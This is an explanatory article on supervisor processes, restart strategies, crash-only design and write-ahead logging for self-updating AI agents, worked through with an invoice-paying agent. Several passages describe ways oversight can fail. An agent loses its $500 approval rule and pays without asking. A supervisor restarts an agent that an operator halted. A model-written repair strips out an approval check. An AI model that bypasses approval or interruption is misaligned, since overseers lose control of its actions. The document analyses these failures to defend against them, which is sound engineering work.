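# How supervisor processes keep a self-updating agent's commitments across restarts

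## What a restart can erase from a self-updating agent

A self-updating agent is an AI system that can change its own code, instructions or tools and then run the changed version. It has to restart to run that version, and the restart erases part of what the old version held, possibly including a reminder to pay a bill or a rule about asking permission. A supervisor is a separate process that starts, monitors, stops and replaces the agent. Whether the agent's commitments survive a restart depends largely on where the agent and its supervisor store them.

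The agent has two parts. The model is the trained network, usually a large language model, that produces the agent's decisions. The harness is the program around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its records. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the harness has to put anything the agent appears to remember back into the model's input. That input, called the context window, has a limited size.

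The word "supervisor" comes from Erlang, a programming language that began in telecom software. Erlang's *Supervision Principles* divides a program into workers, which do the computing, and supervisors, which monitor the workers and can restart one when something goes wrong. Supervisors can also monitor other supervisors, forming a tree. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for keeping the supervisor separate from the agent: a process that has exited cannot start its own replacement. If an Erlang supervisor itself restarts, any workers the program added while running are lost, because the new supervisor works from the original start list.

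Most of these ideas are decades older than language models. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, described the problem behind Erlang, which is that a second machine protects against broken hardware, but a second copy of faulty software has the same fault. Armstrong's thesis reports on research that started in 1981 and assumed that large telecom programs go into service with errors in them. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Work on live updating dealt with systems that must keep running. Ajmani (2005), in *Automatic Software Upgrades for Distributed Systems*, planned for upgrades that reach a network's machines gradually, since some machines are unreachable at any given time. The AI safety work is newer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015),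 in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist shutdown and modification. They also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over whenever the agent builds new subsystems or modifies itself. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

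Agents that edit their own code began as research experiments. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) started with a single coding agent, had it modify its own code repository, and archived the resulting variants, using coding benchmarks to measure progress. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) built on that code. Its agent may edit its entire repository, and the edited copy, its successor, does the next round of editing. After ten rounds, one such agent solved 55.1% of the command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, compared with 43.8% for the agent it descended from. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stayed fixed, as did the loop that passes messages between model and tools, which ran outside the editable code. Each round ran in an isolated container (a sealed environment for running a program) without network access, so a bad successor could do no harm outside the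 experiment.

A deployed agent has customers and unfinished work. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord, and MOSS is a system that rewrites OpenClaw's harness code. In a trial, Cai and colleagues gave MOSS four auditing tasks on which the assistant had done badly. MOSS diagnosed a fault in how the harness handled tool results and changed three files. A background process on the host machine then replaced the old container with a new one. The mean score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the same four tasks were used for both the repair and the test, the gain is evidence that the repair loop works, but it is little evidence of how the assistant does on other work.

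*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit its harness in the middle of a task and continue under the new version. A protected component, the guardian, decides whether the new version takes effect. During one long run in an online role-playing game, the agent made sixteen edits to itself. In one of them, it rewrote the code that assembles the model's input so that it kept only four summaries of earlier turns and left older strategy in storage. A self-update can therefore change how much of the past the next version's model receives.

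Other projects also separate what the agent may edit from what it may not. *Ouroboros* (2026), for instance, keeps its launcher and supervisor apart from the repository that the agent develops.

### Where an agent's state lives

A restart here means any event after which the agent continues without its earlier working memory. This includes a crash, a requested restart, a self-update, and a context reset, in which the harness keeps running but starts the model on a new conversation. These events don't all erase the same things.

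A restart erases anything the program holds only in process memory. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, list caches, connections and partial computations among the losses, and say they take seconds to minutes to rebuild. Parts of the agent itself can also exist only in memory. DeepSeek offers a harness in which every capability is a replaceable plugin, and according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), developers or agents can try out temporary plugins in memory. A crash erases any of these plugins that haven't been saved.

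The conversation is the set of instructions, messages and tool results that the harness sends to the model. It can be lost even while every process keeps running. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left coding assistants on a simulated island for thirty hours and reset the session every hour, while the agents' files persisted. The agents reused techniques from their notes and later did better on set tasks than newcomers. The notes also preserved mistakes, and deleting one false belief from a memory file improved an agent's performance. Compaction causes a milder loss by replacing earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter summary.

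Durable state is information that outlives the process that wrote it, and it is usually stored in files or databases. Whether it survives a failure depends on what fails. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design for a hosted agent service in which the session log, the harness and the agent's working environment shared one container. When the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic moved the log outside the container so that a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last event.

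Restarting the agent or restoring an earlier version of its code does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as a sent email or a bank transfer. Krentsel and colleagues note that such effects need their own recovery procedure. In these systems, a restart also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the weights were trained before the agent started work, so they contain no record of its commitments.

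| Where the state lives | Crash | Requested restart | Self-update | Context reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Gone | Gone, apart from what the harness saves before exit | Gone, apart from what version 1 saves in a form version 2 can read | Survives if the harness process keeps running |
| Conversation given to the model | Gone unless the harness stored it as it went along | Same as for a crash, with time for a last save | Recoverable from storage, but version 2 may select different parts | Gone from the model's input; stored copies remain |
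| Files and databases | Survive, unless they sit on whatever failed or the write was incomplete | Survive | Survive, but version 2 may misread or overwrite them | Survive, but affect the model only if the harness or the model reads them again |
| Outside world | Unchanged; the agent may have no record of its last action | Unchanged | Unchanged, even after a return to version 1 | Unchanged |
| Model weights | Survive | Survive | Survive unless the update installs another model | Survive |

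A requested restart can interrupt active work, as a crash does, if the work takes too long to finish. OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision* documents a "safe" restart that waits up to five minutes for active work to complete, then restarts anyway. Another option skips the wait.

Exo's formal description shows how much of this a designer can protect. Krentsel and colleagues write the state at step *t* as *s*ₜ = (*d*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *π*ₜ), where *d* is durable data such as history and memory, *e* is the sandbox in which the agent works, including its files and running processes, and *π* is the active version of the harness code. Replacing the harness changes *π*, adds an entry to the history in *d* and leaves *e* unchanged. The triple does not include the old harness's own process memory or external records such as a bank's ledger.

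### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads bills from a mailbox, checks them against orders and sends payment requests to the bank. It has to pay a supplier $1,800 on Friday. It needs a manager's approval for any payment above $500, and it has requested approval for this one but has no answer yet. An operator can halt the agent at any time. On Wednesday it sends the bank a request to pay another firm $240, and the request times out. At that moment the agent installs version 2 of itself.

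A commitment is anything that must still bind the agent after the restart, and the invoice agent has all four kinds:

- A pending obligation is an action that the agent owes someone and has not yet completed, such as Friday's $1,800. The $240 may be another, depending on what happened at the bank.
- A standing instruction is a rule that applies to all later work: "get approval above $500".
- An oversight hook is a point where something outside the agent logs, checks or approves what it does. If a separate program holds every request above $500 until the manager approves it, the point where requests pass through that program is an oversight hook.
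- Interruptibility is the property that an authorised person can stop the agent at any time and it stays stopped.

The $500 limit appears twice in that list because the company can state it in the conversation, enforce it with a check in a separate program, or do both. A context reset can erase the statement. The check survives the reset, but it can't enforce the limit if version 2 adds a payment tool that bypasses it.

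The timed-out request is the hardest item to handle. According to *RetryBench* (2026), a call that times out may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without a visible result. Xu (2026) explains in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that retrying risks a duplicate, while treating the action as done may hide the fact that it never happened. Retrying would be harmless if the request were idempotent, meaning that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. This is true of marking an invoice as "paid" but not of sending $240.

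Many payment services avoid this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and refuse to pay again. The sender has to use the same key for the retry, a rule that *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives to the agents it tests. The receiver also has to honour the key, and only one of the four social platforms in that study's simulated publishing tool does.

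Between Wednesday and Friday, then, a good deal can go wrong:

- The reminder for Friday was a timer in version 1's memory. Version 2 has no such timer, and the supplier goes unpaid.
- Version 2 finds the $240 invoice still open and sends the request again under a new key, because the old key was also in memory. If the first request went through, the firm gets $480.
- Version 2 marks the $240 as paid when the bank never received the request. The books look correct until the firm complains.
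- The manager's approval arrives while neither version is running, and no process is there to receive it.
- The $500 rule was in a conversation that version 2 does not load. The agent pays $1,800 without asking, and no error appears anywhere.
- Version 1 saved amounts in dollars and version 2 reads them as cents. The record of 1,800 survives intact, turns into a payment of $18, and falls below the approval limit.
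- The operator halts the agent during the update. The supervisor treats the stopped process as a crash and starts version 2.

Version 2 may also fail to start. Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty self-modification can disable the process that recovery depends on. If an agent replaced itself without a supervisor, nothing would be left to restore version 1. A supervisor can restore the old code, but that doesn't reverse any payment version 2 had already sent. When an operator has put another process manager in charge, OpenClaw does not update itself and leaves that manager to stop it, replace the program and start it again.

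## How supervisors detect failure and restart processes

Armstrong's argument for separating Erlang's supervisors from its workers starts with hardware. A dead computer can't repair itself, so a second one has to detect the failure and correct it. Erlang applies the same arrangement to pairs of processes. It reports the death of a whole machine in the same form as the death of one process, so recovery code can handle both the same way.

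Because of this separation, the worker's code contains little recovery logic, and the supervisor's code is usually generic, so the same supervisor can manage very different workers. Armstrong advises programmers who write workers to "let it crash". His thesis gives the example of a function that translates two processor instructions, load and store, into number codes. If another part of the program passes it a jump instruction, the specification doesn't cover that case, and a programmer who makes up a result hides the error. The function should fail, and the system should record the reason in a log that survives the crash.

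Recovery code can also have faults, so Armstrong proposes a hierarchy of tasks. When a system can't perform one task, it tries a simpler one, run by simpler software that is more likely to work. As the tasks get simpler, protecting the system from damage becomes more important than offering full service. If the invoice agent kept failing, the simpler task might be to collect bills without paying any. A standard Erlang supervisor restarts the same program, so a programmer has to supply any simpler fallback.

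### Starting and stopping processes in Erlang/OTP

In *Supervisor Behaviour*, from Erlang/OTP (Erlang and the set of libraries that comes with it), each process under a supervisor is called a child. A child specification lists what the supervisor needs to manage that process. It must contain an identifier and a start function with its arguments. It can also set when to restart the child, how to stop it, and whether it is a worker or another supervisor.

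Suppose the invoice agent has three child processes, listed in this order: a ledger that records payments, a connection to the bank, and a mail reader that passes on new bills. The supervisor starts them in that order and stops them in reverse. The ledger is therefore running before the bank connection can send anything. At shutdown the mail reader stops first, so no new bills arrive after the bank connection has closed.

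The supervisor restarts a child process by calling the child's start function again. It keeps no copy of the child's memory, so a timer for the $1,800 due on Friday comes back only if the start function reads the due date from durable storage.

The restart type determines whether a child that has stopped comes back:

- A `permanent` child always restarts, even after finishing normally. This is the default.
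- A `transient` child restarts only after an abnormal exit.
- A `temporary` child never restarts.

The mail reader should be permanent, because the agent always needs it. A process that sends a single payment and then exits is safer as a temporary child, because a restart could send the payment twice. If that process crashes, another process has to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

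A separate setting, the restart strategy, determines which other children restart along with the failed one. Under `one_for_one`, only the failed child restarts. Under `rest_for_one`, the children listed after it restart as well, and under `one_for_all` every child does. For the invoice agent, the strategies work out like this:

| Process that fails | Restarted under `one_for_one` | Restarted under `rest_for_one` | Restarted under `one_for_all` |
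|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Ledger | All three | All three |
| Bank connection | Bank connection | Bank connection, mail reader | All three |
| Mail reader | Mail reader | Mail reader | All three |

Armstrong recommends restarting all the processes together when they depend on one another, and restarting only the failed process when they are independent. Restarting more processes clears up more inconsistencies between them but also erases more working memory. Under `one_for_all`, a crash in the mail reader would erase the idempotency key for the $240 payment if the bank connection held that key only in memory.

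To stop a child, a supervisor usually sends it a request to exit and waits, by default for five seconds if the child is a worker. If the child is still running after that, the supervisor kills it with a signal that the child can't intercept. A programmer can skip the wait for a process that has nothing to clean up, or make the wait unlimited. An unlimited wait is the default for children that are themselves supervisors, since they need time to stop their own children. It is riskier for a worker, because the whole tree can't finish shutting down until that worker's clean-up code finishes. For this reason, an unlimited wait is a poor choice for an agent that can edit its own clean-up code.

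A self-updating agent also has to be careful about how it requests a restart. If a child orders its own supervisor to shut down and waits for the result, the two can deadlock, because the supervisor is waiting for the child to exit. If the child intercepts exit signals, the deadlock lasts until the child's shutdown timeout runs out. The documentation recommends that the child finish its work and exit instead. The programmer can configure the supervisor to shut itself down when the child exits.

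### Restart limits and escalation

Restarting works well when the fault came from a temporary condition, such as a lost connection. If the cause is still there, the new process fails in the same way. OTP supervisors therefore limit restarts. If more than *R* restarts occur within the last *T* seconds, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts it or stops too. Passing a failure up a level like this is called escalation. The default limit is one restart in five seconds.

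If a supervisor allows at most three restarts in five seconds and a process crashes every second, the supervisor restarts it at seconds 1, 2 and 3. A restart at second 4 would be the fourth within five seconds, so the supervisor does not restart the process again.

A process that crashes every two seconds never exceeds the limit. At second 8, the last five seconds contain the restarts at seconds 4, 6 and 8, which is three and therefore allowed. The count is the same at every later crash, so the process restarts 1,800 times an hour until someone intervenes. If it sent the $240 payment request at each start and crashed before recording it, it would request $432,000 in an hour, unless the bank recognised the duplicates. For a process that crashes at regular intervals, the limit takes effect only if the interval is *T*/*R* seconds or less, which here is about 1.7 seconds.

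The documentation suggests choosing *R* based on the largest acceptable burst of restarts, then *T* to give a tolerable long-run rate. Five restarts in 30 seconds allows one every six seconds on average. One restart in six seconds gives the same average but rules out two quick attempts in a row. If the period is very long, such as five restarts in an hour, a short burst can use up the allowance, and an unrelated crash almost an hour later then shuts everything down.

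In this advice, the main harm from frequent restarts is that crash reports fill up the logs. But for an agent that acts on the outside world, the harm from a restart depends on what the agent does when it starts. A restart rate that is harmless for a web server may be far too high for an agent that sends payments.

Limits multiply when supervisors are nested. If the top supervisor allows 10 restarts and the one below it also allows 10, the documentation puts the total for a crashing worker at 100, which it considers probably excessive. It suggests allowing at most three at the top. (Counting the first run under each supervisor as well, the worker actually runs 11 × 11 = 121 times.)

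That multiplication assumes that failures reach the upper supervisor fast enough for it to give up. Suppose both supervisors allow three restarts in five seconds and the worker crashes every second. The lower supervisor gives up every four seconds and restarts with an empty count. The upper supervisor receives only one failure every four seconds, well within its limit, so the cycle never ends. With a 60-second period, the upper supervisor would give up at second 16, after 16 runs of the worker. An upper supervisor therefore needs a longer period than the one below it.

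A supervisor's restart type can also stop escalation early. A supervisor that reaches its limit exits with the reason `shutdown`, which OTP does not count as an abnormal exit. If its parent lists it as `transient`, the parent leaves it stopped and the failure goes no further up. When escalation does reach the top supervisor, the application ends, and in some configurations so does the whole Erlang system. A person or a process manager outside Erlang then has to act. OpenClaw has a crash-loop breaker.

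### Telling a dead agent from a slow one

An Erlang supervisor usually detects a crash through an exit signal. The runtime system, which executes Erlang code, sends this signal and the reason for the crash to the processes linked to the one that crashed, so the crashed process doesn't have to report its own failure. If the crashed process's whole machine fails, the runtime on the supervisor's machine generates the signal instead.

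A process that hangs produces no exit signal. One way to detect a hang is a heartbeat, a short message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents in homes and factories in which every agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. A heartbeat shows only that the code that sends it is running. If a background timer sends it, heartbeats can continue while the agent's work is stuck. Many systems, including Wactorz, therefore also set a timeout on the work itself.

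No timeout can distinguish a slow process from a dead one with certainty. *The Trouble with Distributed Systems* explains that separate machines share no memory and learn about each other only through messages over an unreliable network. When messages stop, the other process may have died, the network may have lost its reply, or it may still be working. Shortening the timeout detects dead agents sooner but kills more agents that are merely slow. Armstrong faced the same problem when choosing a timeout for an example program, where he had used ten seconds, and concluded that detecting failures was better left to supervisors. A supervisor can detect a crash without a timeout, but it still needs one to detect a process that hangs.

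Choosing a timeout is harder for language-model agents because a single step may take a second or many minutes. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes OpenAI's Symphony, a supervisor that assigns a coding agent to each open task on a project board. By default, Symphony kills an agent that has produced no event for five minutes and schedules another attempt. A single turn of work can last at most an hour. If an agent ran a test suite for seven minutes without output, Symphony would kill it even though it was working properly, and the next attempt might get stuck at the same place.

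To avoid retrying constantly, Symphony uses exponential backoff, in which the delay doubles after each failure. In the specification's formula, the delay before attempt *n* is

min(10 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, 300) seconds.

The delays before successive retries are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then five minutes from then on. Retries continue for as long as the task remains open and eligible. The agent's working directory persists between attempts, so its files survive when its process ends. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote Symphony's reference version in Elixir, which runs on Erlang's virtual machine, because of the language's tools for supervising processes.

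Mistaking a slow agent for a dead one does the most harm when the supervisor can't kill the old process before replacing it. Suppose the invoice agent runs on a different machine from the supervisor and the network between the two machines fails. The supervisor starts a replacement while the original is still running, so both agents have the same $240 invoice to pay.

Ordinary supervision can keep a language-model agent running for weeks. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent built on Erlang/OTP that one person used for 23 days. Six of its seven specialist sub-agents were `permanent` children, and the seventh, which inspected logs, was `transient`. Supervision handled 714 model timeouts and several sub-agent crashes without manual help. Erlang's virtual machine also interrupts each process regularly to let others run, so one stuck model call did not hold up the scheduler or the email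 reader. The agent's own log classed 383 entries as successes, 97 as partial successes and 14 as failures. Brady does not report how many interrupted jobs the agent later completed correctly, which matters more than uptime for keeping commitments.

### Supervising code that a model wrote

People wrote Springdrift's program and the model only worked inside it, whereas Wactorz also has a language model write the agents' code. When a user types a request, such as turning on a light when a camera detects a person, a planner produces a Python program for each step. The system starts each program as a new agent without restarting anything else. If an agent crashes, its supervisor restarts only that agent, as under `one_for_one`, and the agent reloads its saved state. Wactorz also saves the list of agents to disk so that they restart after a reboot, and it can move a running agent to another machine.

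Wactorz keeps restarting a crashing agent with no fixed limit, but the delay between attempts grows to minutes and eventually to an hour. Kasnesis and colleagues argue that when an agent depends on an outside service, an outage usually ends, whereas an agent that the supervisor had retired would stay down until someone noticed. The growing delay also limits damage fairly well. Once it reaches an hour, an agent that repeats a harmful action at every start can do so only about 24 times a day, compared with 43,200 for the process that crashes every two seconds. But the harm never stops by itself, and the backoff rule doesn't require a person to look at it. OTP's escalation stops the restarts sooner, at the risk of stopping an agent that would have recovered.

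Wactorz does not retry one kind of failure. If an agent's code fails to compile, it leaves the agent stopped and tells the user, since the same code will fail every time. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a more general rule for organisations of agents. A transient error, such as a tool timing out, justifies a retry. A deterministic error, such as a missing permission, should block the task and be escalated, because repeating the same attempt can't succeed. An error that affects several groups of agents should trip a breaker for the whole organisation. A restart counter like OTP's can't distinguish between these errors, so it has to wait for failures to accumulate.

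When code compiles but keeps failing while it runs, Wactorz sends the code and the error report back to the language model, then saves the repaired version that the model writes. Kasnesis and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that counted how often a camera detected a person. The user asked it to save the running total and to divide the total by zero once it reached ten, adding that the system could handle such errors. At a count of ten, the division failed three times in four seconds. The model then rewrote the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12 without resetting. A separate agent that controlled a lamp kept working throughout.

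The model repaired the agent by removing the division by zero, which the user had explicitly asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation: "A repair restores liveness, not intent." The dropped instruction was a deliberate bug in the demonstration, so nobody lost anything.

The same process could make an agent lose its commitments. Suppose the invoice agent's code contacts the manager's approval service before each payment above $500, and the service goes down, so the code raises an error every time. A repair that catches the error and continues would stop the crashes but also remove the approval step. Because Wactorz saves repaired code, every later restart would load the version without the check. The system keeps the new source visible so that an operator can judge it, but the agent is already running by then. Kasnesis and colleagues showed one run of one scenario and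 did not measure how often repairs succeed, so we can't tell from their work how common such losses would be.

### Faults in the supervisor

The supervisor's own code can also fail to keep track of what happened, particularly in systems that copy Erlang's design without its runtime. An OTP supervisor is a single process that does nothing else while it starts or stops a child. This sometimes makes it slow to respond, but it also means that an operator's command takes effect either before the supervisor handles a crash or after it has finished.

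Many other systems use cooperative scheduling, in which each task runs until it pauses to let others run. Supervisors in these systems often interleave their work to stay responsive. In *Supervision Without Blocking*, Uwejan and Dogdu (2026) examined four such frameworks written in Rust, one of them their own. They identified 24 classes of defect, sorted them into seven families, and traced eight of the classes to the loss of the one-event-at-a-time behaviour that OTP provides automatically.

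One defect let a crashing process exceed its restart limit. If someone stopped the process while the notice of its latest crash was still waiting in a queue, the supervisor recorded the crash as a deliberate stop and didn't count it toward the limit. In one configuration, the supervisor also permanently deleted the process's specification, although the process was supposed to be restartable. The reverse mistake, treating a deliberate stop as a crash, would undo the operator's halt of the invoice agent.

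In another defect, new copies of a process reused the old copy's identity, so a delayed notice of the old copy's death could mark its successor as dead. An agent replacing version 1 with version 2 creates the conditions for this error. Uwejan and Dogdu prevent it by numbering every copy and matching each notice to a number. They also found frameworks that could lose death notices when a queue was full, and frameworks in which forcibly stopping a supervisor left its children running unsupervised.

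Uwejan and Dogdu rebuilt their framework to remove all 24 defect classes and ran 241 tests on the result. For two of the classes, they temporarily undid the fix and confirmed that the test then failed, which is stronger evidence than a passing test alone. They note that tests can't rule out further defects and that their evidence covers only Rust code, though they expect the same families to occur in other cooperative systems.

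After the redesign, the supervisor still couldn't stop a task that never pauses, because Wactorz runs as a single Python process with cooperative scheduling. A generated agent caught in an endless loop could therefore block the other agents and the supervisor. On the remote machines that Wactorz sets up, the operating system's service manager has a watchdog that can restart the entire process. Any agent that runs code written by a model needs a watchdog like this outside its own process.

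### Restarting to clear a confused conversation

A language-model agent can fail while its process keeps running and sending heartbeats. It may misread a tool result early, build a plan on the mistake, and keep rereading its own wrong conclusions because the harness includes them in the input to every later call.

Erlang restarts a process to return it to a known state. Restarting an agent also discards the confused or contaminated conversation, which Zhu considers an additional reason to do it. Citing earlier research, Zhu argues that models are unreliable at correcting themselves without outside feedback, so telling the model to think harder in the same conversation is a poor remedy. Zhu proposes loading the last accepted checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state), adding evidence from outside the agent about what went wrong, and giving the new instance a narrower task.

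Zhu adapts OTP's restart strategies for agents. If the failed agent worked alone, only that agent restarts. If other agents used its output, they restart too, because the error may have spread to them. All the agents restart only when they share state that nobody can separate. Repeated failures pass from the temporary worker to its lead agent, then to a reviewer and finally to a person, with the evidence attached. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but has not yet tested the design at scale, so the argument rests mainly on reasoning from how language models use their input.

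The main objection to a clean restart is that it doesn't separate confusion from commitments. If the approval rule existed only in the conversation, it disappears along with the mistaken plan. A mistake that the agent has already written into a file survives the restart, which is how Cloos and colleagues' island agents carried false beliefs across resets. Clean restarts therefore work best when someone other than the confused agent has decided what goes into the saved record, as Zhu's insistence on an *accepted* checkpoint implies.

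Some agents can also clear their own conversations. In *Quine* (2026), each agent is an operating-system process that can save its progress, replace itself with a fresh copy of its program, and continue the same task with an empty context window. The fresh copy keeps the same process identity, so the parent process isn't notified of an exit. A supervisor that counts only exits would miss these restarts, and an agent that kept confusing itself could start over indefinitely without reaching a restart limit.

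## Crash-only design and the durable record

After a restart, a process can resume only what its predecessor saved. Many programs do their final saving during a clean shutdown, which a crash skips. Crash-only design has no clean shutdown. Candea and Fox defined it by two equations, stop = crash and start = recover.

The argument for crash-only design starts from the fact that nobody can build a large system that never crashes. Programs therefore have to survive crashes, and once they do, a separate shutdown procedure is only more code that can contain bugs. Recovery code should also become more reliable, because a crash-only program runs it at every start and exposes its faults early. In an ordinary program, recovery code runs rarely and is hard to test.

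Programs have clean shutdowns mostly so that they can run faster. A file system works faster if it holds some changes in memory and writes them to disk later, but a power cut then loses those changes. Crashing can also make a restart quicker. In an informal comparison by Candea and Fox, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and reboot, but 75 seconds to come back after a crash. Windows XP took 61 and 48 seconds respectively. They lost no important data in either experiment.

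In a crash-only system, each component's off switch is outside the component. On Unix, the command `kill -9` ends a process without running any of the process's own code. The switch works even if that code is faulty or a self-updating agent has rewritten its own shutdown procedure.

For a sudden kill to be harmless, the system has to meet several demands:

- Dedicated stores, such as databases, hold all the important state that must outlive a process. Specialists write these stores, and the remaining program is simpler to restart. The stores must be crash-only too, or the problem has only moved down a level.
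- Something outside each component, such as the operating system, enforces its boundaries so that faults don't spread.
- Every call to another component has a timeout. A caller that gets no answer assumes a failure and reports it, and a recovery program can then restart the silent component.
- Components lease resources for a limited time instead of owning them. If a component dies, its leases run out and the resources become free without any clean-up code.
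- Each request carries the context needed to process it, a time limit, and a mark showing whether it is idempotent. A fresh copy of a component can then pick up the request, and the caller can tell whether resending it is safe.

Candea and Fox had web services in mind, where tasks are short and most requests are idempotent or easy to make so. For other requests, they suggested undoing the operation, compensating for it, or tolerating the inconsistency that a retry causes. A company is unlikely to tolerate a retry that sends a second $240 payment. Crash-only design also doesn't handle components that keep running but give wrong answers.

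### How long restarts take

In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) tested microreboots, which restart single components, on Mercury, a satellite ground station at Stanford. Mercury's components kept no lasting state of their own, so restarting them was safe. The researchers killed each component 100 times and measured how long the system took to detect the failure and recover. They then changed which components restarted together and measured again.

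| Component that fails | Restart everything | Restart only that component | After regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bus | 24.75 s | 5.73 s | 5.73 s |
| Radio tuner | 24.75 s | 5.59 s | 5.59 s |
| Satellite position estimator | 24.75 s | 9.50 s | 6.25 s |
| Antenna tracker | 24.75 s | 9.76 s | 6.11 s |
| Radio control program | 24.75 s | 20.93 s | 5.76 s or 21.24 s |

The estimator and the tracker synchronise when they start, so restarting one made the other fail. Restarting both at once was faster than restarting them in turn. The radio control program combined a hardware connection that was stable but slow to restart with a command translator that crashed often. Separating the two parts let the translator restart in 5.76 seconds, while the hardware connection still needed 21.24 seconds.

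That split shows why recovery time matters as much as the failure rate. The fraction of time a system is down is

MTTR / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recover. The operators estimated that the radio control program failed about every ten minutes. With a full restart each time, Mercury would be down for 24.75 / 624.75 of the time, or about 4%. If nearly all those failures came from the translator, restarting it alone would cut this to about 1%, without fixing a single bug.

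In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues also tested restarting individual components, or microrebooting, on an auction website with 500 simulated customers. They moved the site's important state into separate stores and measured ten restarts of each component. Most components came back in 411 to 601 milliseconds, while restarting the whole server process took about 19 seconds. In a longer test, they introduced three different faults ten minutes apart. An average of 3,917 customer requests failed per process restart, compared with 78 per microreboot.

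Microreboots also make false alarms tolerable, because each one causes only 78 failed requests. Fifty of them cause 3,900, slightly fewer than one process restart. A supervisor could microreboot a healthy component 49 times for every real failure and still cause fewer failed requests than one that detected every failure perfectly but restarted the whole process.

These systems had short tasks and little to lose, while an invoice agent may wait days for one approval. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, a study of agent systems that run in containers, reports that 37% of those that need durable state lose it on an ordinary restart. Of 61 systems that run work in the background, 54 have no way to resume an interrupted run, so a restart can discard a run that is only waiting for a person's answer.

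### Checkpoint, log and replay

A checkpoint is the simplest record from which a process can resume. It is easy to restore, but it lacks anything that happened after the save. Saving more often narrows that gap but can interrupt or slow the process. In *Otherworld*, Depoutovitch and Stumm (2010) cite one measurement in which saving a database server with a single client left it unresponsive for over a second, and another in which saving a small virtual machine every ten seconds added 15 to 27% to running times. They also warn that restoring an old checkpoint can undo changes that a client believed were final.

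A write-ahead log records the changes made between checkpoints. Before the program makes a change, it appends a description of it to the log and waits until that entry is safely stored. After a crash, the program loads the last checkpoint and replays the later log entries, reapplying their changes in order.

Suppose the invoice agent saved a checkpoint on Wednesday morning, after line 40 of its log. It contains the $1,800 due on Friday and the unanswered request for the manager's approval. Without a crash, the log would continue like this:

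| Line | Entry | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Bill received: $240 | The harness calls the model |
| 42 | Model's decision: pay it now | The harness prepares a payment request |
| 43 | Intention: request $240 from the bank, key K7 | The harness sends the request |
| 44 | Result: bank confirms payment K7 | The harness updates the books |
| 45 | Bill marked as paid | The agent moves on to other work |

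Recovery takes three steps:

1. The new process loads the checkpoint, which restores the Friday payment and the pending approval.
2. It reads the log from line 41 and updates its state to match each entry. During this step it sends nothing to the bank and does not call the model.
3. At the end of the log, it compares what the agent had started with what it had finished, and continues from there.

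If the crash comes after line 42, the log contains a decision to pay but no intention to contact the bank. The harness always writes the intention before sending a request, so it can't have sent one. The new process writes line 43 and sends the request.

A crash after line 43 is harder to recover from. The old process may have died just before sending the request, or the bank may have received it and paid. The log is the same in both cases, so the new process has to check with the bank or, if the bank recognises keys like K7, resend the request under that key.

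Writing the entry after the payment would be worse, because a crash between the two would leave the log ending at line 42, and the new process would pay again with no sign that anything was wrong. The write-ahead rule still leaves some uncertainty, but the log shows exactly which action is uncertain.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that stores each planned model call, tool call or outgoing message before starting it. If the process is killed at any instruction, the next process repairs the conversation through its ordinary start-up steps, so there is no separate resume procedure. This is close to Candea and Fox's second equation. But Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge (line 43) that acting on the world and recording the result are still two operations, and a crash can happen between them.

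### Why replay is harder for a language-model agent

Some systems recover by running the interrupted task again. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that this assumes deterministic and idempotent execution. A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same behaviour. A language-model agent normally isn't, because its harness samples the model's output, so a second run can produce a different decision. Without line 42, the model might decide on the second run to wait until Friday or to pay the $240 in two parts. The new plan would not match what the old process had already done.

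The remedy is to log every model output and tool result, then reuse them during replay. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores earlier outputs from its log without calling the model or the tools again. Once the log runs out, however, the harness calls the model again, so two recoveries from the same log can continue differently.

Restoring a checkpoint also leaves the agent's effects on the outside world in place, and it can bring back a permission the agent has already used. Suppose the manager approves the $1,800 payment once, the agent pays, and the harness restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The approval looks unused, and the agent pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses ACRFence, a prototype that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and consulting it after every restore. The record helps only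 if someone has correctly identified which effects are irreversible. Such safeguards are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that offered any rollback mechanism.

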